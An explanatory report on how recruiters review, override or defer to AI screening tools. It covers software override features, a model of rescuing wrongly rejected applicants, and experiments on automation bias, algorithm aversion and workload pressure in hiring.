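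Correcting a score also stops the agent from advancing the applicant. If a recruiter changes a criterion from "not met" to "met", the recruiter has to advance the applicant manually. The applicant's chat link still works, but the software does not evaluate the answers, because evaluating them could undo the recruiter's correction. The applicant could therefore spend a while writing answers that nobody reads unless the recruiter opens the transcript.

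The stop button does not halt everything at once. A recruiter cannot recall an email that invites someone to chat, although stopping the agent makes the link invalid. People who have already started chatting can finish. In Workable's example, an applicant who enters the chat at 10.00 can continue after the recruiter stops the agent at 10.01. This is considerate to the applicant, but a faulty question would still reach everyone who was mid-conversation.

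HR Brew reports that LinkedIn's agent can handle basic screening questions after hours, including those about work authorisation and relocation. Workday (2026) advertises an agent that screens applicants for basic qualifications and schedules interviews with those who qualify. If an agent rejected someone at 11pm and emailed them straight away, a recruiter who arrived at nine could reverse the decision but not prevent the email. Holding rejection emails until midday would give the recruiter three hours to review the decision.

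How much a reviewer can see also depends on when the software acts. Hirevire's *Auto-Disqualify Applicants Who Don't Meet Must-Have Criteria* (2026) announced a feature that stops applicants partway through the form if they fail a required condition, before they reach the media questions. This saves applicants time but gives a reviewer who later opens the application less to judge it by. Indeed's AI Recruiter adapts its questions to each applicant's answers, so two people may answer different questions, and a reviewer would need both transcripts to compare them fairly.

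### What makes an override easy or costly

The default setting matters most when no reviewer acts. Kula does not reject applicants by AI score unless the employer sets a threshold, and it recommends reviewing scores manually for a while before setting one. This trial period will reveal wrong rejections only if reviewers read the low-scoring applications. An older help page from JOIN describes an optional timer that rejects applicants who are still in screening after a set period, unless a recruiter cancels the rejection. The timer can therefore reject applicants nobody has looked at.

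Aotal lets employers set two score thresholds. The software takes one action on applicants who score above the upper threshold and another on those who score below the lower one, and the employer can leave everyone in between to a person. This helps applicants with borderline scores, but it would not help someone who scored 15 because the parser missed most of their CV.

SmartRecruiters says that employers cannot use its AI scores to automatically reject people or move them between stages. Its knock-out questions still reject people automatically, as SAP's *Creating Rejection Screening Questions* explains. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* sets a similar rule for the university's own hiring, telling staff never to eliminate candidates based on AI output and to document their own reasons.

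Bulk buttons make agreeing with the tool much less work than disagreeing with it. In Workday's HiredScore, a recruiter can reject any number of people at once but must change grades one at a time, from each candidate's profile. Kula's *Rejecting a candidate* warns that a bulk rejection gives everyone the same reason and the same email, and suggests a second look if the group is mixed. A recruiter might reject the 650 people below the cut-off in the example by filtering the list, selecting everyone and picking one reason. To keep one of them in the process, the recruiter has to find the application, read it and move the person by hand.

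A written reason makes it possible to check an override later. But if reviewers must give reasons only when they depart from the tool's advice, following the advice becomes quicker than overriding it. The effect of requiring a second approval also depends on which decisions need it. Reviewers who need a manager's signature for each low-scoring applicant they advance will probably advance fewer. Requiring a signature on each bulk rejection would at least make a second person responsible for it.

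Products differ in whether they learn from overrides. When recruiters remove a lead from Fetch, Workday's feature for finding past applicants, Workday asks them for reasons so that the AI can make better recommendations. LinkedIn's agent learns each recruiter's preferences from feedback, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. Computer Weekly adds that a preference, such as one for a certain level of experience, should carry over into later searches.

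A tool that learns from overrides may also learn a recruiter's prejudices. Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* says the company removes learning from recruiters' past decisions if it finds that such learning creates or worsens bias in selection rates. Even fair reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because they mostly read high-ranked applications, so their overrides would seldom give the tool examples of applicants it had scored too low.

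### The chain a rescue depends on

To rescue someone whom the tool wrongly set aside, a reviewer has to open the application, recognise the error and act on it. On average,

rescues = S × P(opened) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

where S is the number of suitable people the tool set aside, and each probability assumes that the step before it has happened.

Suppose the tool again sets aside 800 of 1,000 applicants, but is much better than in the earlier example and misses only 25 suitable people instead of 120. These numbers are illustrative. If the employer checks a random 5% of the 800, the reviewer opens 40 applications, which include 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 suitable people on average. If the reviewer recognises half of the suitable people and advances everyone they recognise, each check advances about 0.6 suitable people on average. Slightly more than half of such checks would advance none.

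| Check | Applications opened | Suitable people among them | Recognised | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 40 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Random 5%, but the reviewer advances only half of those recognised | 40 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Random 20% | 160 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The 40 just below the cut-off, if 8 of the 25 are there | 40 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone set aside | 800 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

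Assuming that reviewers recognise half of the suitable people whose applications they open is not especially pessimistic. In Cecil and colleagues' experiments, people who received wrong advice decided correctly only a little over 60% of the time. In the random 5% check, opening more applications could still help most, because 95% of the suitable people are missed when their applications go unopened. But reading all 800 would take most of the time the employer hoped to save.

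Checking applicants just below the cut-off is efficient if the tool's errors are mostly small. It misses knock-out mistakes and badly parsed CVs, which can end up anywhere. To find some of the badly parsed CVs, reviewers can start with applicants the software failed to score, whom Kula labels "Failed" and Workable lists under a "No score" filter. A random check finds fewer overlooked applicants per application reviewed, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

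Software can make recruiters more or less likely to look at rejected candidates, which is the first step in overriding a rejection. Sprout's *How to Use Knockout Questions* says that recruiters get no new-candidate email about people rejected by these questions, so they have to remember to look. Workable shows how many people its agent has disqualified, and clicking the number opens the list.

Reversing a rejection after it has been sent helps only if the applicant still wants the job. If 80% do, the random 5% check recovers 0.5 applicants instead of 0.6.

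### Review before the decision and review on request

An employer can check applications before it rejects anyone, or wait until a rejected applicant asks for a review. These approaches catch different errors. Data protection law in the UK and EU entitles some rejected applicants to ask for a review.

An applicant may know something that the file does not show, for example that they clicked "no" by mistake when asked about their right to work. A reviewer who opens the application sees only the "no" and, without contacting the applicant, probably has no reason to doubt it. An applicant can also point out a missing job or qualification, which saves the reviewer from searching for it.

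Applicants are much less able than reviewers to spot faulty criteria. In Recruitee, for instance, they see neither the criteria nor the results. A reviewer who reads 40 rejected applications before the decision might notice that many of the stronger ones have career gaps, but a reviewer who handles one applicant's request for review sees only that application. Requests also don't correct undeserved high scores, because applicants who get an interview have little reason to ask for a review.

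Suppose that 16 of the 800 ask for a review, and that one of them is among the 25 suitable people. If that applicant explains the error and the reviewer recognises it 80% of the time, the reviewer rescues an average of 0.8 people by reading 16 applications. On these invented numbers, reviewing on request does better than the random check, which rescued 0.6 people for 40 applications read. But the result depends almost entirely on who asks. If none of the 25 does, the reviewer rescues nobody.

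Some applicants will not ask about a rejection because they do not know they were rejected. In Kula, an employer that sets a score threshold but does not turn on the rejection email rejects applicants without telling them.

Requests also arrive late, so the employer may have filled the interview slots or the job by the time a reviewer agrees with the applicant. A successful request can still help other people if the employer checks other applications for the same fault. If one applicant shows that the software ignored the languages section of their CV, the employer can find other rejected applicants who listed languages there and rescore them without waiting for complaints.

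## Whether reviewers follow or reject the tool's advice

A reviewer who notices a tool's mistake and can correct it may still follow the tool, and a reviewer may also overrule the tool when it is right. Experiments have produced both results. In one, people followed a tool's racial preferences about 90% of the time. In another, HR and banking professionals picked the applicant their tool favoured only about 55% of the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, probably because people in the first experiment had little reason to disagree with the advice.

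### Following a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Half were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two were White, two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth had a CV written for a different job. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. A green tick marked the candidates the AI recommended, and a red cross the others.

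Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, and moderately biased advice favoured one group less consistently. The favoured group differed between participants and jobs.

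The researchers simulated the AI's advice. To set the moderate bias, they ran the CVs through three real language models and copied how often these preferred White candidates, which was about 74% of the time for the well-paid jobs. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), simulation let the team keep to those rates. In the same article, the study's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, called access to real hiring data "almost impossible".

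The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which participants chose both White candidates:

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

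Choices without advice did not differ significantly from choices with neutral advice. When the tool's advice was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as the tool did.

### What the 90% measures

Participants had to choose three people and only four were qualified, two from each group, so their choices always split two to one between the groups. The 90% is the share of scenarios in which they chose both members of the favoured group. Participants who resisted the advice still chose one member of that group.

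The gap between individual candidates was therefore smaller than "90%" suggests. When the tool severely favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, a White candidate had about a 95% chance of being chosen and a non-White candidate about 55%, so the selection-rate ratio was 0.58. The ratio was 0.71 under moderate bias and almost exactly 1 without advice. A ratio of 0.71 is still worrying for an employer, especially because the moderate bias came from real models.

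The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, also wrongly calls the participants recruiters. They were crowdworkers from Prolific, and the researchers did not select them for HR experience. About 39% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. Participants earned $8.65 for roughly 25 minutes' work, regardless of how well they chose.

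The candidates' qualifications matter more for interpreting the result. Other people had rated the work histories in advance, and the researchers used the four most similar ones for each job. Someone who accepted both ticks therefore saved time without choosing weaker candidates. A tick is a reasonable way to break a tie for a single vacancy, but harm appears over many vacancies when the same tool breaks every tie in favour of the same group.

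The experiment does not show whether people would accept a plainly bad recommendation, because the one unsuitable candidate was never recommended. The researchers treated choosing him as a sign of inattention and dropped those scenarios, 345 out of 2,300. They dropped another 429 because an error in the first wave had shown some participants the wrong mix of recommendations. That left 1,526 scenarios.

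Doubting the tool's advice reduced its influence but did not remove it. Participants who afterwards called the advice poor quality were still 45% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool severely favoured the other candidates. Those who said the advice had not been important to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise bias more easily when it matches stereotypes. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how much a tool influenced them.

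### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs.

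The applicants were real people, though the job was artificial. Earlier, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. The HR professionals chose whom to "hire" for this task, and their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right, at about 17 cents a sum. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much the borrower had given back.

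About a third of the professionals had no tool. Another third had a "fair" tool, which predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The rest had a "generic" tool that also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

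Before choosing, all the professionals rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then saw their own preferences in a table. Those with a tool also saw its preferences in the same format, and the tool graded each applicant on every characteristic and overall.

Participants showed algorithm aversion. Even when the tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either tool every time, but they followed the advice so rarely that the groups with tools earned no more than the group without one.

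The tools may have looked better in the experiment than they would in use, because the researchers built them from the same 528 applicants whom the professionals then judged and did not test them on anyone else. A recruiter might therefore lose less by ignoring a similar tool when judging new applicants.

### How a tool that people rarely follow still discriminates

Without a tool, the participating professionals favoured women over men. With the fair tool this difference disappeared, while the generic tool led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. The fair tool did not reduce the professionals' own considerable nationality bias. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer candidates of their own nationality.

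A tool with only a weak influence on reviewers can still skew selection if it always favours the same group. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and the tool recommends the man each time. If reviewers choose the man 55% of the time, they select 550 men and 450 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.82 times the men's. The employer's records would show reviewers overruling the tool in 45% of cases, which looks like vigorous oversight.

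The fair tool's effect on gender bias suggests that a tool can also influence reviewers for the better. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) reports on a study of HR professionals in which AI designed for inclusion reduced discrimination against disabled people. Reviewers can also improve on a tool. In the Danish field data in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's.

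The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It reports that people followed both tools equally, but omits how seldom they followed either. Participants were closer to ignoring the tools, but without that detail a reader could easily think they obeyed them blindly.

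### What the professionals said about overriding

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held group sessions in which participants thought aloud while repeating part of the task. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Such a reviewer could recognise that a tool discriminates and still accept its advice if they believed the employer wanted the result.

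The reviewers were happy for AI to analyse data, but less keen for it to guide decisions. They trusted it least to assess soft qualities and doubted that it could rate interviews, which may partly explain why they followed its advice so little. Their doubt was reasonable, because the interview score in the experiment came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Recruiters have much the same problem at work with the applicants they reject. The 13 participants were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in AI or fairness than their colleagues.

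### Accepting advice that is wrong

Unlike these two experiments, an earlier one measured how often people accept advice that is mistaken about someone's qualifications. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave online workers eight real professional biographies and asked them to find the four people in a given occupation. The other four people had an occupation that is easily confused with the target, such as physicians when the workers were looking for surgeons.

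Some workers had no help. Others saw recommendations from a deep neural network, a simpler "bag of words" model based on which words appear in the text, or random selection. The screen looked the same in all three cases, and the instructions allowed workers to disregard the advice.

| Source of advice | Correct choices by the model alone | Correct choices by people with its advice | Wrong recommendations people accepted |
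|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Bag of words | 83% | 72% | 76% |

These figures are averages over the six tasks. People without advice chose correctly 58% of the time, so both trained models helped, but people with a model still did worse than the model alone.

Random advice influenced people's decisions, even though it barely changed their accuracy. They accepted 62% of its mistakes, when they would have made only about 42% of those mistakes without advice. The advice was right half of the time, so its good and bad influence roughly cancelled out.

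People accepted more of the bag-of-words model's mistakes than the neural network's, even though nothing on the screen distinguished the two. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler model's choices easier to understand. For example, a physician's biography that mentions surgery several times might mislead both the model and a hurried reader. These mistakes are particularly dangerous in hiring because whatever misleads the tool can also mislead the reviewer.

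The simpler model also passed on more gender bias. For surgeons, people without advice identified men correctly six percentage points more often than women, a difference that was not significant. The gap was 16 points with advice from the bag-of-words model, the same as the model's own gap, and three points with advice from the neural network. But people given random advice had a gap of 13 points, even though that advice had no built-in gender preference, so chance probably explains part of this pattern.

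### Agreement and influence

A reviewer who never looks at a tool's advice will still agree with it some of the time. To estimate how often advice changed a decision, an analyst has to allow for this:

share of decisions changed = (A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

A is how often people agree with the tool when they see its advice, and B is how often they would have made the same choice without it. The formula applies to choices between two outcomes and assumes that the advice never leads anyone to switch to the opposite choice. If 50 of 100 people would have chosen the applicant the tool recommends anyway, and 90 do so after seeing the advice, the advice changed 40 of the 50 decisions it could have changed, or 80%.

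| Experiment | Agreement with advice | Expected without advice | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | 85–91% | 41–59% | 67–81% |
| Peng and colleagues, wrong random advice | 62% | 42% | About a third |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 55% | 50% or slightly more | At most 10% |

The first and last results are further apart on this measure than when compared as 90% and 55%. The influence was at least six times as strong in one experiment as in the other, and any explanation has to account for that difference.

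### Whether warnings and training help

Telling reviewers that the tool makes mistakes takes little effort and seems likely to reduce automation bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people in Austria, nine in ten of them full-time students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

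The experiment varied the instructions people read and how far the dashboard aggregated its data. One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Within each group, some people saw a single percentage score for each applicant and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

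| Instruction | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first and second job | Own rating of their decisions, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 8.3 | 4.10 and 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 and 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 and 4.19 | 4.16 |

Only the warning about errors reduced automation bias, in that people checked more. They opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job, and for the second they spent 32 seconds instead of 15 reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking did not change significantly, and neither did the number of correct choices. The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on checking or the number of correct choices.

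The warned group rated its own decisions significantly higher than the group with the basic description did. The concern for employers is that a warning could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement in accuracy, since every group got more than four out of five right.

The level of aggregation made little difference. People who saw a single score spent less time on the first page (106 seconds against 181 for the first job), but checked the details about as much and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregated data, though their results hardly support this. They also suggest planting errors in the tool and telling reviewers when they miss one, because experiencing a failure tends to change behaviour more than hearing about one. This seems more promising than another notice on the screen, but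 their experiment did not test it.

Wilson and colleagues' 13% effect is often taken as evidence for training against bias. About half of their participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. In this roughly five-minute test, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "White" shares a key with words such as "competent" than when another group does, researchers interpret the difference as a sign of an unconscious association.

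Participants who took the test first chose Black or Hispanic candidates about 13% more often for well-paid jobs and Asian candidates about 13% less often for badly paid jobs. Both changes go against common stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13% estimates are uncertain. People's test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes just before choosing, and the experiment did not check whether it lasted.

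### Whether people notice the bias

Reviewers often have no warning that a tool is biased. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 German speakers, most with no HR experience, to review eight applicants for each of two jobs. A simulated algorithm had scored the applicants, and participants could change any score with a slider. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about ten points below equally qualified Germans.

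When asked directly afterwards, 54 of these 130 people said the algorithm had favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 whose algorithm was fair, which suggests some of the 54 were guessing. More than half of the first group missed a consistent penalty even though equally qualified German applicants were on the same screen.

People's edits nevertheless narrowed the ten-point gap between German and Turkish applicants by about four points on average, compared with the changes others made to the fair scores. How much someone edited was unrelated to whether they reported a bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing a pattern.

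### Why one experiment found deference and the other aversion

Wilson and colleagues and Gaudeul and colleagues set up their experiments differently in almost every respect:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Online participants in the US | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany |
| Candidates | Four equally qualified, one unsuitable | Pairs who differed in education, income and other ways |
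| Pay | Fixed | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance |
| Information about the tool | A new tool to help with hiring | What it used, and whether it might discriminate |
| Own preferences | Not stated before choosing | Stated first, then displayed |
| Form of the advice | Tick or cross | Grades for each characteristic and overall |

The candidates probably account for much of the difference. People who see four equally good CVs need some way to leave one out, and the ticks provide it. The professionals could see differences between their candidates. Someone who believed that education predicts arithmetic skill had a reason to disagree with a tool that gave education little weight, and could see from the grades exactly where they disagreed.

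Payment should have encouraged the professionals to follow the tool, since they earned more when they did. They may not have believed this, and the experiment gave them no feedback to change their minds. A bonus for good decisions does not make people use good advice if they are confident their own judgement is better.

The warning about discrimination cannot explain much of the aversion either. The researchers assured participants with the fair tool that it would not lead them to discriminate, yet these participants followed it no more than the others did. Kupfer and colleagues' results also suggest that a written warning has a modest effect. A more general statement that the tool was fallible might have mattered, but neither experiment included one.

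Asking people for their preferences and then displaying them may have mattered more. Someone who has just said that interviews are highly important and then sees this in a table might feel bound to choose accordingly. Every professional went through this step, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much difference it made. Employers could easily test it by having reviewers write down what they are looking for before they see any scores.

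The effect of professional experience is harder to assess. The interviews suggest that it may make people more confident in their own judgement. But hiring experience did not predict choices in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and wrong advice still influenced HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiments. A recruiter who has used a good tool for months may also put less effort into checking it, which a half-hour experiment would not show.

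Neither experiment seems to have been replicated as of December 2026. The most useful replication would have professional recruiters use the same tool to compare equally qualified candidates and candidates whose qualifications clearly differ. If the recruiters followed the tool when candidates were equally qualified and overruled it when they were not, employers would know that the main danger is in close calls.

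### Whether people follow advice that suits them

Some researchers think people follow a tool when it agrees with what they already believe and reject it when it doesn't. This would be a serious problem for human review, because a reviewer prejudiced against a group would accept a biased tool's low scores for that group and overrule a fair tool's high ones.

The idea has some support outside hiring. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias, but it did find that people were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative verdict when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped minority.

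Their own evidence from hiring is weak. They compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much participants changed the scores for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, with people who had warmer feelings making slightly larger changes for the manager's job (a correlation of 0.16, ignoring the sign). The measure counted changes in either direction and for any applicant, so it does not show that these people raised Turkish applicants' scores. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to notice the bias, but their feelings explained only about 5% of the variation.

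The Joint Research Centre's experiment provides a better test, though its paper describes the result inconsistently. Selective following means that a tool has more influence on people who already agree with it. Agreement alone doesn't show this, because a reviewer who prefers men will often agree with a tool that favours men without ever looking at its advice.

Suppose that, without a tool, reviewers who prefer men choose the man 55% of the time and those who prefer women choose him 45% of the time, a gap of ten points. A tool that favours men then raises the first group's rate to 65%. If reviewers follow only advice that matches their preference, the second group stays at 45% and the gap grows to 20 points. If the tool influences all reviewers equally, the second group rises to 55% and the gap stays at ten points.

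Gaudeul and colleagues found the second pattern. Participants' preferences affected their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. The abstract reports this correctly, but the conclusion says that people followed the generic tool more when it matched their preferences, which would happen even if the tool had no influence. Their estimates don't support selective following, although the tools had so little influence overall that a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

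People may be more selective when they choose which tool to use. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment outside hiring, participants read advice from several AI advisers, then chose advisers for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards advisers that had recommended the decision that fit their own values, even over one that had given reasons they shared but reached a different decision. A hiring manager who tries several ranking tools and keeps the one whose shortlist looks right could similarly bring in their own preferences, and would then rarely need to override the tool.

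## How workload, targets and management pressure shape the review

Most participants in these experiments judged a few applicants at a time, and none had a manager waiting for a shortlist. A recruiter at work has a queue of applications, other vacancies to fill and often a boss who wants the tool to succeed. These pressures tend to occur together, but each could affect overrides differently, and most of the relevant tests were done outside hiring.

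| Pressure | How it could reduce overrides | How it could increase them | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many applications | The reviewer opens fewer of those the tool set aside | Reviewers grow suspicious of polished high scorers | Simulated service job: people used the advice more |
| Little time per vacancy | Accepting advice is quicker than checking it | A hurried reviewer goes by first impressions and ignores the tool | Pathologists: more weight on the advice |
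| Productivity targets | Each override takes time that counts against the target | A recruiter short of candidates reopens rejected applications | Government casework: speed only |
| Orders to use AI | An override looks like resistance | Recruiters who resent the tool look for faults | Interviews only |
| Having to justify disagreement | Agreeing needs no explanation | Writing reasons makes the reviewer look harder | No direct test, but people followed AI less when an evaluator could see it |
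| Blame for a bad override | Following the tool is easier to defend | Fear of a bad decision makes the reviewer check more | Online diagnosis task: people accepted more wrong advice when more was at stake |

### How long the reading takes

In the example vacancy, the tool set aside 800 of 1,000 applicants. Reading those 800 applications at three minutes each would take 40 hours, a full working week. A reviewer with two hours can read 40 of them.

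| Time per application | Time to read all 800 | Number read in two hours | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 40 hours | 40 | 5% |
| 1 minute | About 13 hours | 120 | 15% |
| 20 seconds | About 4.5 hours | 360 | 45% |
| 9 seconds | 2 hours | 800 | 100% |

If an employer allows two hours for a person to review 800 applications, each gets an average of nine seconds. That is long enough to see a score and a job title, but hardly long enough to find a qualification the software missed. At three minutes each, a person could read only 40 applications in that time, so the employer could accurately claim human review of only 5%.

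Finding no mistakes in that 5% is weak evidence that there are none in the rest. If 25 of the 800 are suitable, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 40 will include none of them about 27% of the time. The employer could then truthfully report that it had checked and found nothing wrong.

Three minutes is an assumption, and some recruiters read much faster. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua timed professional recruiters as they judged short applications without AI. They took about 20 seconds per application and got 28% of their decisions wrong, even though they only had to assess each applicant's maths ability.

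A recruiter with ten vacancies like this one would need 400 hours to read everything the tools had set aside. The UK regulator found that employers used these tools mostly when they received many applications, which is when reading them all is least realistic.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Dell'Acqua's paper includes a simple model of when checking is worth the effort. The tool's output implies that an applicant has some probability p of being suitable. The reviewer can follow the tool at no cost, or read the application carefully at a cost C. A correct decision is worth 1, and careful reading always produces one. Reading is worthwhile only if

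C < p < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, the reviewer reads the application of everyone whose chance of being suitable is between 10% and 90%. A longer queue plausibly raises C, because reading one application takes time away from the others. At C = 0.3, the reviewer reads only applications from people with a chance between 30% and 70%, and rejects someone with a 20% chance without reading their application. A badly parsed CV could easily be among those that go unread.

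The model assumes that disagreeing with the tool takes no extra effort. Suppose instead that each override takes effort k, perhaps because the reviewer must write a justification or argue with a manager. Reading a low-scoring application is then worthwhile only if p is above C ÷ (1 − k). With C at 0.1 and k at 0.5, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. Making overrides harder therefore discourages reading as well as overriding, and the employer sees only that its reviewers rarely disagree with the tool.

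Real reviewers don't do this calculation, and careful reading sometimes gives the wrong answer. But some experimental evidence supports the effect of workload. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider gave people a laboratory task in which they served arriving customers with an algorithm's advice. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* Participants were more willing to use the advice when the workload was high. Those with a high workload and a good algorithm increasingly defaulted to its advice as the task went on, and worked especially fast. The better algorithm also improved their recommendations, so relying on it was not necessarily a mistake.

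The effect of time pressure alone is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The experts relied on the AI significantly more for these images, although their own first estimates still influenced their answers slightly more than the AI's did. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding that people rely on automation less when time is short.

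Evidence on productivity targets is thinner still. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which randomly chosen cases came with a suggested completion date. The dates raised timely completion by about four percentage points. Deadlines can evidently change how fast people work, but this result doesn't show how well they check. A recruiter with five days to produce a shortlist could meet the deadline by working late or by leaving low-scoring applications unopened, and the employer's figures on speed would be the same in both cases.

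### Better tools and less effort

Dell'Acqua's main experiment tested whether a better tool makes recruiters less careful. It predates today's hiring products, but it used 181 professional freelance recruiters with at least a year of HR experience. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. Every decision had a right answer, because Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths.

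Some recruiters had no AI, while the others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. They learned its accuracy from the instructions. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. Dell'Acqua based the results on the other 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
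|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool followed its advice much less often than those with the 85% tool, and spent about ten seconds longer on each application. Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, so it did not clearly make them lazier. The weaker tool made people work harder, perhaps because they knew it needed checking.

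The extra effort made little difference to accuracy, and the one-point gap between the two groups was not significant. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool scored 7.4 out of 10 and those with the better tool scored 7.2, a difference of borderline significance. These figures do not support a popular book's claim, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than those with none.

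Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have got 85% right by accepting every recommendation. The published averages are probably too rough to show whether these recruiters intervened too much. They imply that, out of every 100 recommendations, the recruiters overruled about 8 of the 15 wrong ones and 18 of the 85 right ones, which would be too much intervention. But the same calculation implies that recruiters with the weaker tool overruled 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided.

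Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but thinks the effects on time and effort are more likely to. The two tools' descriptions differed in several words as well as the percentage, so it is unclear which difference recruiters responded to. The results suggest that an employer should measure again how carefully reviewers check the tool after an upgrade, since those who scrutinised the old version may not scrutinise the new one, but they are not a good reason to buy a worse tool.

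### Recruiters who feel in control

Dell'Acqua told recruiters exactly what to look for. At work, AI may write the criteria as well as score candidates. A reviewer can then disagree with every score and still be judging candidates by the tool's standards.

Surati and colleagues found this repeatedly in their 22 interviews with US recruiters. One recruiter called herself "the deciding factor". A director of recruitment said his company didn't use AI for real hiring decisions. Yet his team had Google's Gemini transcribe conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and rubrics for scoring candidates. He said the results needed little work.

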